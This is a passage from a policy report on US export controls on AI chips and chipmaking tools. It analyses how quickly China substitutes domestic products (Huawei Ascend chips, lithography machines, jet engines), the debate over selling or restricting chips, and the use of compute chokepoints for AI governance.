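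Meituan did not name the chips' maker in that account, but its engineers describe handling errors in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between processors, so at least some were probably Ascends. The engineers struggled with broken hardware, failed connections and unstable arithmetic. They cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 percent and wrote their own versions of basic operations so that the same calculation would always give the same answer. Meituan had been adapting its work to Chinese chips since 2023, according to 王, in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*.

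Meituan's figures also allow a rough estimate of how well the chips worked. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so LongCat-2.0 needed about 6 × 48 billion × 30 trillion = 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than half outside researchers' estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The cluster processed a steady trillion tokens a day, which works out to about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, or 67 trillion per chip.

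DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported figures for its 2024 V3 model that work out at about 340 trillion operations a second per chip on Nvidia's H800, five times Meituan's rate. The gap overstates the difference in hardware. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia's chips handle twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Meituan may not have had all 50,000 chips working at once. Still, the gap suggests that Meituan made up for weaker chips mainly by using a large number of them.

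Chinese developers say that chips are scarce. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Both had an interest in explaining why they trailed American companies, but admitting a shortage might also put off the customers and staff they were competing for.

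Chinese chips have made more headway in running models. Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX confirmed at once that their hardware could run LongCat-2.0, according to China Economic Review's *China's Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026). An open-source project lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems. A Chinese analyst told Tao of the state-run Global Times that companies that had planned to run models on the H200 would now have to revise their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips.

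### Which government shut Nvidia out?

Huawei announced the first Ascend 910 in 2018, four years before BIS restricted AI chips, and had TSMC make it, so American controls did not create the Ascend line. But they did force Huawei to find another manufacturer, and they gave its chips customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Meituan probably would not have spent three years adapting to Chinese chips if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

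Since 2025 the pressure to replace American chips has increasingly come from Beijing. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had about as much raw computing power as all the accelerators Huawei shipped in 2025, even assuming those were all 910Cs. Washington had licensed H200 sales, and Chinese companies were short of computing power, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. Chinese import policy, as well as American export policy, therefore does much to explain why Huawei's order book was sold out in 2026.

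Beijing's policy is hard to separate from Washington's because it is partly a response to US policy. Washington's reversals on the H20, like its short-lived 2025 licence rule for chip design software, gave Beijing reason to expect that it could rely on the H200 only until the next dispute.

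## How long does substitution take, and what sets its speed?

Turkey was test-flying a replacement for a Canadian drone camera about a month after losing access to the original. China has been trying to make its own fighter engines for half a century and still cannot match the best foreign ones. Most of that difference comes from the products themselves, but some depends on the definition of success and the chosen start date.

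### Three clocks

It helps to time three events separately, with every clock starting when the control takes effect.

This report measures the time to a substitute product up to its first use in a buyer's own aircraft, data centre or factory, even on trial. A laboratory prototype doesn't count. SMEE, the Shanghai lithography company, had a prototype DUV machine in 2011, but it never achieved sustained sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Kim Hyung-joon, a materials scientist at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results. Publicising a prototype can also bring in money long before anyone can use the machine.

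The share clock stops when substitutes supply a quarter of the affected market. That threshold is arbitrary, but by then the state imposing the controls has usually lost much of its leverage. The parity clock stops when the substitute matches the best version of the restricted product then on sale, so the standard rises if the original seller keeps improving its product.

| Substitute | Control began | First working product | A quarter of the market | Parity |
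|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet copies of IBM's System/360 | 1964 (product announced) | early 1970s (about 8 years) | unknown | |
| Ariane rocket | 1968 | December 1979 (11 years) | by the mid-1990s (under 30 years) | by the mid-1990s |
| Strong encryption software | before 1990 | by 1997 | by 1997 | by 1999 |
| ITAR-free Spacebus | March 1999 | April 2005 (6 years) | | |
| Rare-earth processing outside China | 2010 | 2013 (3 years) | | |
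| Accelerator for Tianhe-2 | August 2014 | September 2017 (3 years) | June 2018 (4 years) | |
| EUV machines | 2019 | | | |
| Turkish drone camera | October 2020 | November 2020 (1 month) | unknown | |
| Chinese coating, etching and polishing tools | October 2022 | already on sale | by 2025 (3 years) | |
| Chinese AI accelerators | October 2022 | already on sale | by 2026 (4 years) | |
| Chinese immersion DUV machines | September 2023 | 2025, on trial (2 years) | | |
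| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | unclear | | |

The computer row starts with IBM's announcement of the System/360 because CoCom had already been restricting computers long before then. The encryption dates are the dates of surveys that counted products rather than sales.

Several of the other start dates are debatable. Ariane's figure falls from eleven years to under six and a half if we count from when ministers approved the rocket. The figure for Chinese chipmaking tools doubles from three years to six if we count from the Huawei listing of 2019.

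The shortest times mostly reflect work that engineers had done before the controls. Aselsan had spent several years on its camera, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chip four years before Washington restricted AI chips. The Spacebus, the Soviet computers and Ariane had less of a head start and took six to eleven years to reach a first working product. EUV has already taken seven years. These figures are probably too optimistic as a general guide, because histories rarely cover companies that gave up on a substitute.

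The parity column lists only a rocket and some software. Yet Chinese accelerators took a large share of their home market while they were clearly worse than Nvidia's. Buyers who cannot get the better product, or expect to lose access to it, don't need a substitute that matches it.

### Why fighter engines take decades

Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that parity takes so long because weapons are now too complex for copying to save much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. A modern fighter has far more parts, working under far more extreme conditions, and a tiny error in one of them can destroy the aircraft.

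In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli gave examples of problems that stolen drawings rarely warn of. A turbine blade may contain slight impurities, its cooling holes may be a little too wide, or a perfect part may corrode because of the metal next to it. The drawings may also be out of date. The engineers who know how to avoid these problems learned by making mistakes, and each holds only a small piece of the knowledge, so hiring one of them doesn't help much either.

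China's fighter engines are the Gillis' best evidence. *Powering Proliferation* (Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues) recounts that Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey engine in 1976. Production was supposed to start in about ten years but did not start until 2013. Export controls can't explain most of that delay, because Rolls-Royce was helping, and Britain let it keep supplying the engine for a time even after the 1989 Western arms embargo.

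China also bought Russian engines and copied one of them to make the WS-10. It began work on the more powerful WS-15 in the late 1990s and first flew it on the J-20, China's main stealth fighter, in 2022. Holderness and colleagues report that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones.

Mauro Gilli said in 2019 that China had spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade, and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests for reasons its engineers couldn't work out. He was answering the objection the Gillis hear most often from political scientists, that a determined government will find a way.

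Later developments have given the objection more support. A J-20 with Chinese engines made its public debut in 2021 (Li 2026, *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A*), and the WS-10 has since become the standard engine for new J-20s, although it was supposed to be a stopgap. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick 2026) reports that the upgraded J-20s rehearsing for an air show on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10s, and that it is unclear how many aircraft have the WS-15.

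So the Gillis were right about parity, but China no longer depends on Russia for its best fighter's engines. If an engine lasts a quarter as long, an air force has to buy four times as many for the same flying hours, which is expensive but keeps its planes in the air.

Airlines are more demanding customers. China's C919 airliner uses engines from CFM, an American-French company, and Washington briefly suspended their export in 2025. The Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, has passed most of its tests and should be certified in 2027 or 2028, according to *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026). The aircraft will then need retesting because the new engine affects the loads on the wing and the flight controls.

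The complexity argument applies much better to lithography machines than to AI chips. A data centre can make up for weak chips by adding more, as Meituan did when it trained a model on 50,000 of them. But a fighter designed for two engines can't carry six weaker ones, and adding lithography machines doesn't help a chip factory if they put the circuits in the wrong place.

### ASML's long road to EUV

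A Japanese engineer, Hiroo Kinoshita, projected the first images with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the mid-1980s. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers began paying American national laboratories to develop the method, and ASML joined the effort soon afterwards. ASML delivered two demonstration machines to research centres in 2006, but chips made with EUV did not go on sale in large numbers until about 2019. Even the company that succeeded therefore took some thirteen years to get from demonstration machines to large-scale use, with help from the world's largest chipmakers.

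Much of the delay came from the light source. ASML's machines had sources of roughly 10 watts in the early 2010s, and the company didn't reach the 250 watts needed for volume production until 2017.

Reliability is the other difficulty. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Suppose any failed part stops the machine, and each part has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given month. With 100,000 parts, the machine has only a 37 percent chance of running all month without stopping (0.99999^100,000). Parts that are ten times as reliable raise this to 90 percent. Real machines can tolerate some failures, but the calculation shows why good parts from nearly every supplier are not enough.

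China had a prototype by late 2025. If it takes thirteen years to turn that into a useful machine, as ASML did, it will have one in about 2038. The light source suggests an earlier date. In October 2026, Langdao Silex reported 15 watts, which is similar to what ASML had in the early 2010s if the two companies measure power in the same way. Another six or seven years of work would then produce a useful machine in 2032 or 2033.

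A follower has some advantages. Chinese engineers already know that firing a laser at molten tin works, whereas ASML and its contemporaries spent years on methods that did not. Some of the Chinese engineers also used to work for ASML. But ASML could buy mirrors from Zeiss and light sources from Cymer, a Californian company it later bought, and the Chinese team has to replace both. A machine that factories can use looks possible in the early 2030s, but only if most things go well.

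### Suppliers, customers and money

Chinese firms have gained market share faster in chipmaking tools that are easier to make. Between 2019 and 2024, by CSET's figures, their share of the world market for machines that test the simplest chips rose 24 percentage points, to 69 percent. They gained 9 points in dry etching, almost nothing in lithography and nothing in atomic layer deposition. The same government supported all these toolmakers, and they shared a home market, so state money can't explain most of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because foreign controls varied from tool to tool.

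Substitution goes faster when a country has skill in a related product, and sometimes it can buy that skill. In 2016 a state-backed Beijing investor bought Mattson Technology, an American company that makes machines for stripping photoresist from wafers. Mattson is a large part of why China tied with Japan for first place in that small market by 2024. BIS has since put the company on the Entity List. In jet engines, where China had no such shortcut, it has usually been about 30 years behind the West. Its naval turbines, which use similar but simpler technology, took closer to 15 years.

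A maker can also have the skill but lack suppliers. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's engine designers but imported 80 to 90 percent of its machine tools between 2009 and 2019. It was rebuilding its own machine-tool industry to replace imports when it was sanctioned for seizing Crimea in 2014. The sanctions cut off components that the industry imported, so its output fell from 3,871 machines in 2014 to 3,367 in 2015.

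China's new immersion DUV machines have a milder version of this problem. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries by Chinese suppliers have held back output in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. Each machine also needs a suitable laser, a photoresist and equipment to apply the photoresist.

Access to other foreign suppliers can speed up substitution or slow it down. Japanese parts help a Chinese company finish its lithography machine, but when ASML sells a finished machine in China, the Chinese company loses a customer. Russian engines probably had both effects, since they gave Chinese engineers something to copy and gave the air force less reason to accept a bad local engine. A former employee of the toolmaker NAURA, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), said that chipmakers such as SMIC preferred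 American tools and hardly gave Chinese firms a chance until the restrictions of 2024. The market share figures suggest that the change began earlier, but the account is consistent with access to foreign tools slowing substitution.

The size of the market determines how many failed attempts a new supplier can pay for. China's chipmakers are the world's largest buyers of chipmaking equipment, spending $55.9 billion a year, according to Financial News (2026). If Chinese toolmakers get 23 percent of that, they take in about $13 billion a year. Most of this money comes from tools they can already make, and it can fund work on the ones they can't. Alcatel had no comparable income from its ITAR-free satellites, selling eight in about a decade.

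State money helps most when customers are willing to try the result, and before the controls, as CSIS notes, Chinese factories mostly were not.

### Chasing a leader that keeps moving

A simple formula shows why parity takes so much longer than a first product. If the follower is G steps behind, improves by f steps a year and the leader improves by l steps a year, it catches up after

G / (f − l) years

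If a follower starts 10 steps behind and takes two steps a year while the leader takes one, it catches up in ten years. Catching up takes twenty years if the leader takes one and a half steps a year, and five if the leader stops.

The Chinese immersion machines due for delivery in 2026 are reportedly comparable to a model that ASML introduced in 2008, according to All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year*. Immersion lithography has advanced fairly slowly in those eighteen years, and the 2008 model could already print lines as fine as today's immersion machines can. ASML has since improved mainly how accurately one layer lines up with another and how many wafers the machines print per hour. Both matter a great deal to SMIC, whose multiple exposures depend on accuracy.

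Producing enough machines is a separate problem. Reuters reports that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, took over teams from several lithography start-ups and now leads production. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to have a commercially viable immersion machine for 7-nanometre chips between 2032 and 2038, most likely around 2035. The news of production in July might justify a somewhat earlier date, but five machines on trial are still far from a product that factories would buy if they had a choice.

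### How far can one good year be projected?

Chinese-made tools rose from 25 percent of the equipment installed in Chinese factories in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, according to industry association figures reported by TrendForce. The ratio of Chinese to foreign machines is a better basis for projecting further growth than the percentage share, because adding ten points a year would take the share past 100 percent in 2032.

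The Chinese-made share of new machines in Chinese factories rose from 25 to 35 percent in a year. The odds therefore rose from 25/75 = 0.33 to 35/65 = 0.54, and the log-odds rose by 0.48, from −1.10 to −0.62. If the log-odds keep rising at that rate, the share would reach 50 percent (log-odds of zero) in 0.62 / 0.48 = 1.3 years. It would reach 90 percent (log-odds of 2.20) in (0.62 + 2.20) / 0.48 = 5.9 years, or by about the end of 2031.

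Two observations make a weak trend, and a different measure gives a different date. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* reports that the domestic share of China's spending on chip equipment rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 23.2 percent in 2025. If the log-odds of that share keep rising at the same rate, 0.31 a year, it would reach 90 percent in late 2036. Yole expects growth to slow, with the share reaching 39 percent by 2030. At that pace, it would not reach 90 percent until 2048.

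More seriously, a high average can hide dependence on one type of foreign machine. If lithography takes 20 percent of a factory's equipment budget and Chinese firms supply everything else, the local share is 80 percent, but the factory cannot make chips without the foreign lithography machines. The smallest local share among the essential steps is a better measure of independence. In Yole's figures for 2025, lithography had the smallest share, at under 5 percent.

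The odds method also assumes that the share can rise to 100 percent. If, in this example, Chinese firms can replace every tool except lithography machines, the share will level off at 80 percent and never reach 90. The two curves look much the same in their early years, so the 2025 figure isn't enough to tell which one China is on.

The missing machine need not stop production at once, because Chinese factories already have several hundred foreign DUV machines, which will keep working as long as somebody can maintain them. Chinese companies were still aggressively buying advanced DUV machines in 2024, when only certain named firms were barred from buying them, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. A shortage of lithography machines would therefore limit how fast China can add capacity for advanced chips before it threatened existing capacity.

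### Could AI shorten the wait?

AI tools can already do a lot of engineering work, and Chinese companies can use capable ones, such as Meituan's LongCat-2.0, without American permission. Lithography machines need extensive software to correct constantly for heat and vibration, so better programming tools should help their makers.

Much of the time substitution takes goes to building and testing hardware. The CJ-1000A jet engine has to run at high altitude, in ice and after ingesting water and birds before Chinese regulators will certify it. Suppose a ten-year project needs four years for design and software and six for construction and testing. If AI makes the design and software work four times as fast, the project still takes seven years. If better design also removes a third of the construction and testing, it takes five.

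AI may help least with knowledge that engineers gain only through practice, because someone has to record that experience before a model can learn from it. ASML has years of data from machines running in customers' factories, while its Chinese rivals have data from a few machines on trial.

Faster engineering with AI shortens China's time to a first working product even if ASML's engineers use AI too, because that time depends only on the follower. The time to parity depends on both sides' speeds. In the earlier example, the follower moves two steps a year and the leader one, so a 10-step gap takes ten years to close. Doubling both speeds cuts that to five years. If AI instead triples the leader's speed and raises the follower's by only half, both move at three steps a year and the gap never closes.

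## Would selling more or restricting more slow China's substitution?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls would only speed up Chinese self-reliance, and that sales keep China dependent on American computing power. Anthropic, the American AI developer, and many security analysts want the controls tightened. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, treats these positions as opposite ends of the American debate. Both companies would gain from their own advice, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want them.

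The case for selling more is that each order Nvidia wins deprives Huawei of revenue and of fault reports that would help it improve its next chip, and keeps Chinese programmers writing software for Nvidia's hardware. *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, adds that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips. Nvidia put the cost of the 2025 restrictions on its H20 chip at $5.5 billion.

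Supporters of tighter controls answer that Beijing has funded its chip industry since 2014 and will keep doing so whatever Washington does, so American chips only add to what China makes. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) says the January 2026 rule on the H200 could allow sales of up to a million H200s to China. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, thinks the controls are a significant reason Chinese chips are falling further behind. He estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

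Much of the disagreement is about timing, according to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. Anthropic and its allies think AI may soon build its own successors, and that the United States has only a short time to use its lead in computing power. They also argue, by Rhodium Group's account, that American developers can realistically slow down for safety only if China slows too. If the next three years are decisive, a Chinese lithography machine that works well in 2035 hardly matters. Huang expects AI to develop more gradually, which makes China's long-term dependence on American technology more valuable.

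Whether a sale raises or lowers China's total computing power depends on how many Chinese chips it prevents. A processor sold to Alibaba adds one immediately. Suppose, using invented figures, that Huawei would have made 10,000 dollars in profit on the same order, and that every 50,000 dollars it invests lets it make one more chip a year for five years. The lost profit would have paid for a fifth of a chip a year, or one chip over the five years, so the sale would leave China's total unchanged. To reduce the total, it would have to prevent more than one chip.

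### Chips that Beijing turned away

The sales that Washington has offered since 2025 probably did far less to slow substitution, because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and later kept most of the H200s out. American sales cannot take customers from Huawei if the Chinese government reserves those customers for it. The prospect of easier imports did not make the industry relax either. *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (Ruwitch, 2025) described Chinese chip companies hurrying to escape Western restrictions just as Trump seemed ready to loosen them.

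Beijing let some H200s in. A government that controls imports can admit foreign chips while local ones are scarce and shut them out once local makers need the orders. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by August 2026, so Huawei probably lost no sale to an H200 that arrived that month. That H200 added to China's computing power almost in full, as advocates of restriction say.

The argument for selling was stronger before 2022, when most Chinese companies could still buy foreign products and ignored the local ones. Continued open trade might have kept them dependent for years longer. Restoring that dependence would be hard now, because Chinese buyers have seen Washington ban sales, license them and ban them again. CSIS similarly argues that allies have less reason to trust American controls after Washington traded some away in tariff talks.

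### Controls on chips and controls on tools

A control protects Chinese firms that make the restricted product and hurts those that use it. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei. A ban on foreign etching machines sends customers to AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, but takes machines away from SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips. That ban can speed up substitution in tools while slowing it in chips.

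Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market nearly tripled as the controls tightened, which weakens the claim that tool controls slow all substitution. For coating and etching machines, the controls more likely helped Chinese substitutes than slowed them.

But a chip factory needs every production step, and Chinese suppliers are still weakest in lithography and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI, a research group, calls memory the main limit on Huawei's output. If Huawei has only Chinese memory, Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from almost 3 times to 9. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia a lead of about 99 times in total computing power, so Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory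 supply, it would reach about 11 percent.

On this reasoning, selling finished chips while withholding the tools and memory needed to make them would hurt Chinese chipmakers most. The United States and its allies did nearly the opposite for two years. They restricted the best AI chips in October 2022 but let ASML keep selling most of its immersion lithography machines. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Chinese buyers still took 70 percent of those machines in 2024. The policy protected Huawei's market while leaving SMIC with the equipment to supply it.

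Selling chips while withholding chipmaking tools also has drawbacks. It would immediately give Chinese developers more computing power, the outcome Anthropic most wants to prevent, and Beijing could refuse the chips again.

### Two years' warning

When controls tighten gradually, buyers can see what they are about to lose while they can still buy it. Nvidia sold slower processors to China for a year after the first chip rule. BIS judged that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (Allen 2025, CSIS). The delay was longer for lithography. The American Enterprise Institute counts two years in which buyers could stockpile older immersion machines before the Dutch rules covered them.

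Suppose a Chinese chipmaker wants 20 lithography machines a year and a usable local model is five years away. An immediate ban would leave it 100 machines short. With two years' warning, it could double its orders, buy 80 machines before the ban, and end up only 20 short.

Trade figures fit this pattern. *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), uses monthly export data from 2017 to August 2024 to compare products under American controls on China with products and destinations that the controls did not affect. American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent. Equipment exports from the other suppliers, which included the EU, Japan and Singapore, rose by 66 percent on average, or about 11.5 billion dollars a year. The EU's rose by 139 percent and Japan's by 65 percent.

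American equipment exports did not clearly fall, so the extra European and Japanese machines can't all have been replacements for American ones. Chinese factories were probably also stockpiling in anticipation of more restrictions. The rise was larger after the controls of November 2023 (74 percent) than after those of October 2022 (28 percent), which is consistent with stockpiling. But China was also building many new factories at the time, and Bonnet and colleagues can't cleanly separate stockpiling from ordinary growth.

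Gradual tightening is clearly bad at denying China capacity. Its effect on Chinese substitutes is less certain, because a chipmaker that has stockpiled ASML machines has little urgent reason to test Chinese ones. Officials also have reasons to go slowly, since they learn what each rule missed and allied governments need time to pass their own.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. In one scenario, Trump makes a deal with Beijing that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the other, the administration and Congress enforce limits on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows. The last column below converts the ratios for 2030 into Chinese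 computing power per 100 units in the United States.

| American policy | Chinese production | Ratio, 2027 | Ratio, 2030 | China per 100 US units, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | grows slowly | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| Transactional | grows fast | 7 | 3 | 33 |
| Strict | grows slowly | 12 | 17 | 6 |
| Strict | grows fast | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The last column shows that American policy and Chinese production matter about equally by 2030. Fast Chinese production adds 13 or 14 units under either policy, and strict enforcement removes 13 or 14 units at either rate of production. The ratios are harder to interpret because they make strict enforcement look like a gamble on Chinese production, with a result of either 17 or 5.

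Huang and Anthropic disagree about how American policy affects Chinese production, and the scenarios treat the two as independent. The table can still be used to test Huang's argument. Even in the best case for selling, where selling keeps Chinese production slow and restricting makes it fast, China would have 20 units in 2030 under either policy on Rhodium Group's figures, and strict enforcement would leave it with much less in 2027.

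The tie might not last, because Chinese-made chips and the factories behind them would keep multiplying after 2030, and Washington could not shut them down. It could cut off access to chips that Chinese companies rent from American cloud companies, so renting preserves dependence better than selling. The figures are also rounded, and they cover only computing power inside the United States, not what American companies run abroad.

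Both scenarios assume that Washington can stop smuggling and unregulated renting. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is about a million chips, more than Huawei shipped in 2025.

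Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan lists the first country a shipment goes to, while China lists where the goods were made, so the difference includes servers that passed through Malaysia or Indonesia. Some of these are ordinary servers, which are legal. But the average price on those routes was $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs.

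Rhodium Group considers an inconsistent mix of the two policies most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep changing. Beijing would meanwhile keep pursuing self-reliance. This could combine the drawbacks of both policies, since chip sales would help Chinese AI developers while the threat of restrictions kept customers buying from Chinese chipmakers.

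### Is there a best level of strictness?

In a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, summarised in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), moderately strict controls work best. Very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation, while lax ones let evasion continue. The most effective controls combine careful enforcement with compliance costs that companies can bear.

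A small calculation shows what this kind of result depends on. Let x be the strictness of the controls, from 0 for free trade to 1 for a total ban. Imports are 100(1 − x), and the controls provoke extra local production of a·x², which starts small and then climbs steeply. The rival's total is

100(1 − x) + a·x²

If a is 80, the total is 100 under free trade, about 69 at x = 0.625, and 80 under a ban, so a middle level of restriction is best. If a is 40, the total keeps falling until it reaches 40 under a ban, so a ban is best.

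If even a mild control provokes most of the response, local production could grow with the square root of x instead. With a at 80, the total then peaks at 116 when x = 0.16, so a partial control can be worse than either free trade or a ban.

The Chinese record looks more like the square-root version, in which even mild controls prompt a lot of substitution. Even the short-lived licence rule on chip design software redirected Chinese funding, and many factories switched tools before anyone had cut them off. If fear of being cut off drives most of the substitution, Washington has already prompted much of what strict controls would cause, and loosening them would reverse little of it. That favours strict controls now, though it might also have been a good reason not to start imposing them.

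Other models start from different assumptions. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, a paper in the Journal of Chinese Political Science, uses a game in which the United States moves first, and concludes that American dominance in chips can force difficult trade-offs on China. This conclusion follows fairly directly from assuming that the dominance lasts.

*GPS-Bench* (2026) had AI models play 13 governments and companies affected by the 2022 chip controls. Most ended up favouring changes to the controls, but the model playing China's government favoured keeping them because they justified its push for self-reliance. This matches what Beijing did with the H200, but language models often recommend compromise, and these were probably trained on accounts of the real events.

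### What allies can undo

*A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) describes how other suppliers can undermine a control in the longer run. When a country cuts off supply at a chokepoint, less productive firms that could not compete before find it worthwhile to enter the market. Unless nearly all the existing suppliers and the newcomers cooperate, the control fails and helps foreign firms at the expense of domestic ones.

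CoCom came closer to full cooperation than anything the United States has now, but it still had breaches. Norway's Kongsberg took part in Toshiba's sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. In the recent trade data, Taiwan was the only other supplier whose exports of chips and equipment to China fell after the American controls. Bonnet and colleagues attribute the decline to Taiwan's close ties with the American industry.

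An ally that tightens its own export controls risks losing Chinese supplies. In January 2026 China restricted certain exports to Japan, and in the first two months its sales of the affected products to Japan fell by 43 percent, according to CSIS. Shipments of rare earths fell by 78 percent. A Japanese government asked to tighten its controls on chipmaking tools has to weigh that risk against a benefit that goes largely to American AI companies.

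CSIS recommends small coalitions of willing countries for export controls. The main existing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, takes about three years to agree on a control and includes Russia. Allies could also help as customers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that only their combined demand and production can match China's scale. A larger allied market would also partly address ITIF's concern about how American chipmakers would pay for research without sales to China.

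Washington can use the foreign direct product rule to impose its controls on allied companies, but those companies then have a reason to remove American parts from their products, as Alcatel did with its satellites. CSIS warns that seemingly arbitrary controls have this effect.

### Servicing ASML's machines

The American Enterprise Institute wants Congress to close what it calls the lithography loophole. Its proposal would control machines by capability, such as how accurately they align one chip layer with the next, regardless of the buyer's stated use. It would presume denial of advanced lithography exports to any buyer in China, because unlisted companies can now buy machines that listed ones cannot. The proposal would also stop ASML and other allied firms from servicing the capable machines already in China.

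The servicing ban would have the quickest effect on production, because China already owns several hundred immersion machines. If it has 300, and losing ASML's engineers puts 10 percent of them out of action each year, China would lose 30 in the first year, more than the 20 its own manufacturers plan to make in 2027. But if Chinese technicians can keep nearly all of them running, the ban would achieve little beyond taking work away from ASML. The ban would also remove the foreign engineers best placed to notice what the machines are making.

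The institute raises several objections to its own proposals. Chinese companies could buy restricted parts separately and assemble the machines at home, so it would extend the controls to vital components later. ASML sold nearly $12 billion of equipment to China in 2024, more than a third of its revenue, and the Dutch government would resist losing those sales. China would probably retaliate. The institute accepts these drawbacks because it considers them less harmful than letting Huawei make advanced chips in quantity.

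A further objection is that a servicing ban would give Chinese lithography companies the customers they most need, just as AMEC and NAURA gained business when YMTC lost its American suppliers. SMIC would have a reason to put up with a poor Chinese lithography machine. But AMEC and NAURA already had products that worked, while the Chinese immersion machines are still on trial or in limited use. A ban now would probably reduce China's output of advanced chips for several years and end its need for ASML sooner.

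The institute favors trying diplomacy first and applying the direct product rule to Dutch machines only as a last resort. The legal basis for applying the rule is that the machines' light sources come from Cymer in California. But diplomacy also gives Chinese buyers time. Chinese factories could stock up on spare parts during the 150 days that the MATCH Act would give allied governments to align their controls.

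## What does this predict for AI oversight that depends on control of chips?

Export controls on chips aim to hold particular countries back. Some researchers want to use the same chokepoints to let governments see who is training very powerful AI systems and stop them if the risk looks too great. Chinese-made chips badly weaken any such scheme that the United States would have to impose on China, but they do much less damage to one that both governments want.

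### Why chips?

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict RSA encryption. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and their holders can keep others from using them.

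Clusters large enough to train the best models are also hard to hide. According to Sastry and colleagues, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. There are surely more now, but each still needs permits and a large electricity supply.

Above all, few companies make the chips. In early 2024 Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre AI processors, TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and only ASML sold EUV machines. If those three companies cooperated, a government could find out where nearly every new advanced chip went. Sastry and colleagues discussed an international register of AI chips, mandatory reporting of large training runs, and hardware that would start a risky run only if several parties agreed. Not all of them favoured these ideas,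 and they listed decoupling, in which buyers leave the American supply chain, as a risk.

The proposals concentrate on training because running a finished model takes far fewer chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train and only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model and copied it, controlling the chip supply can do little to stop its use.

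### Denial, conditional sales and verification

Governments could use control of chips in three ways, and foreign substitutes affect each one differently.

Denying a country chips gives it a strong reason to make its own, and each chip it makes reduces the effect of the denial. But even if denial doesn't stop China from building AI chips, it can still leave China with far fewer than the United States, which is enough if the aim is to stay ahead.

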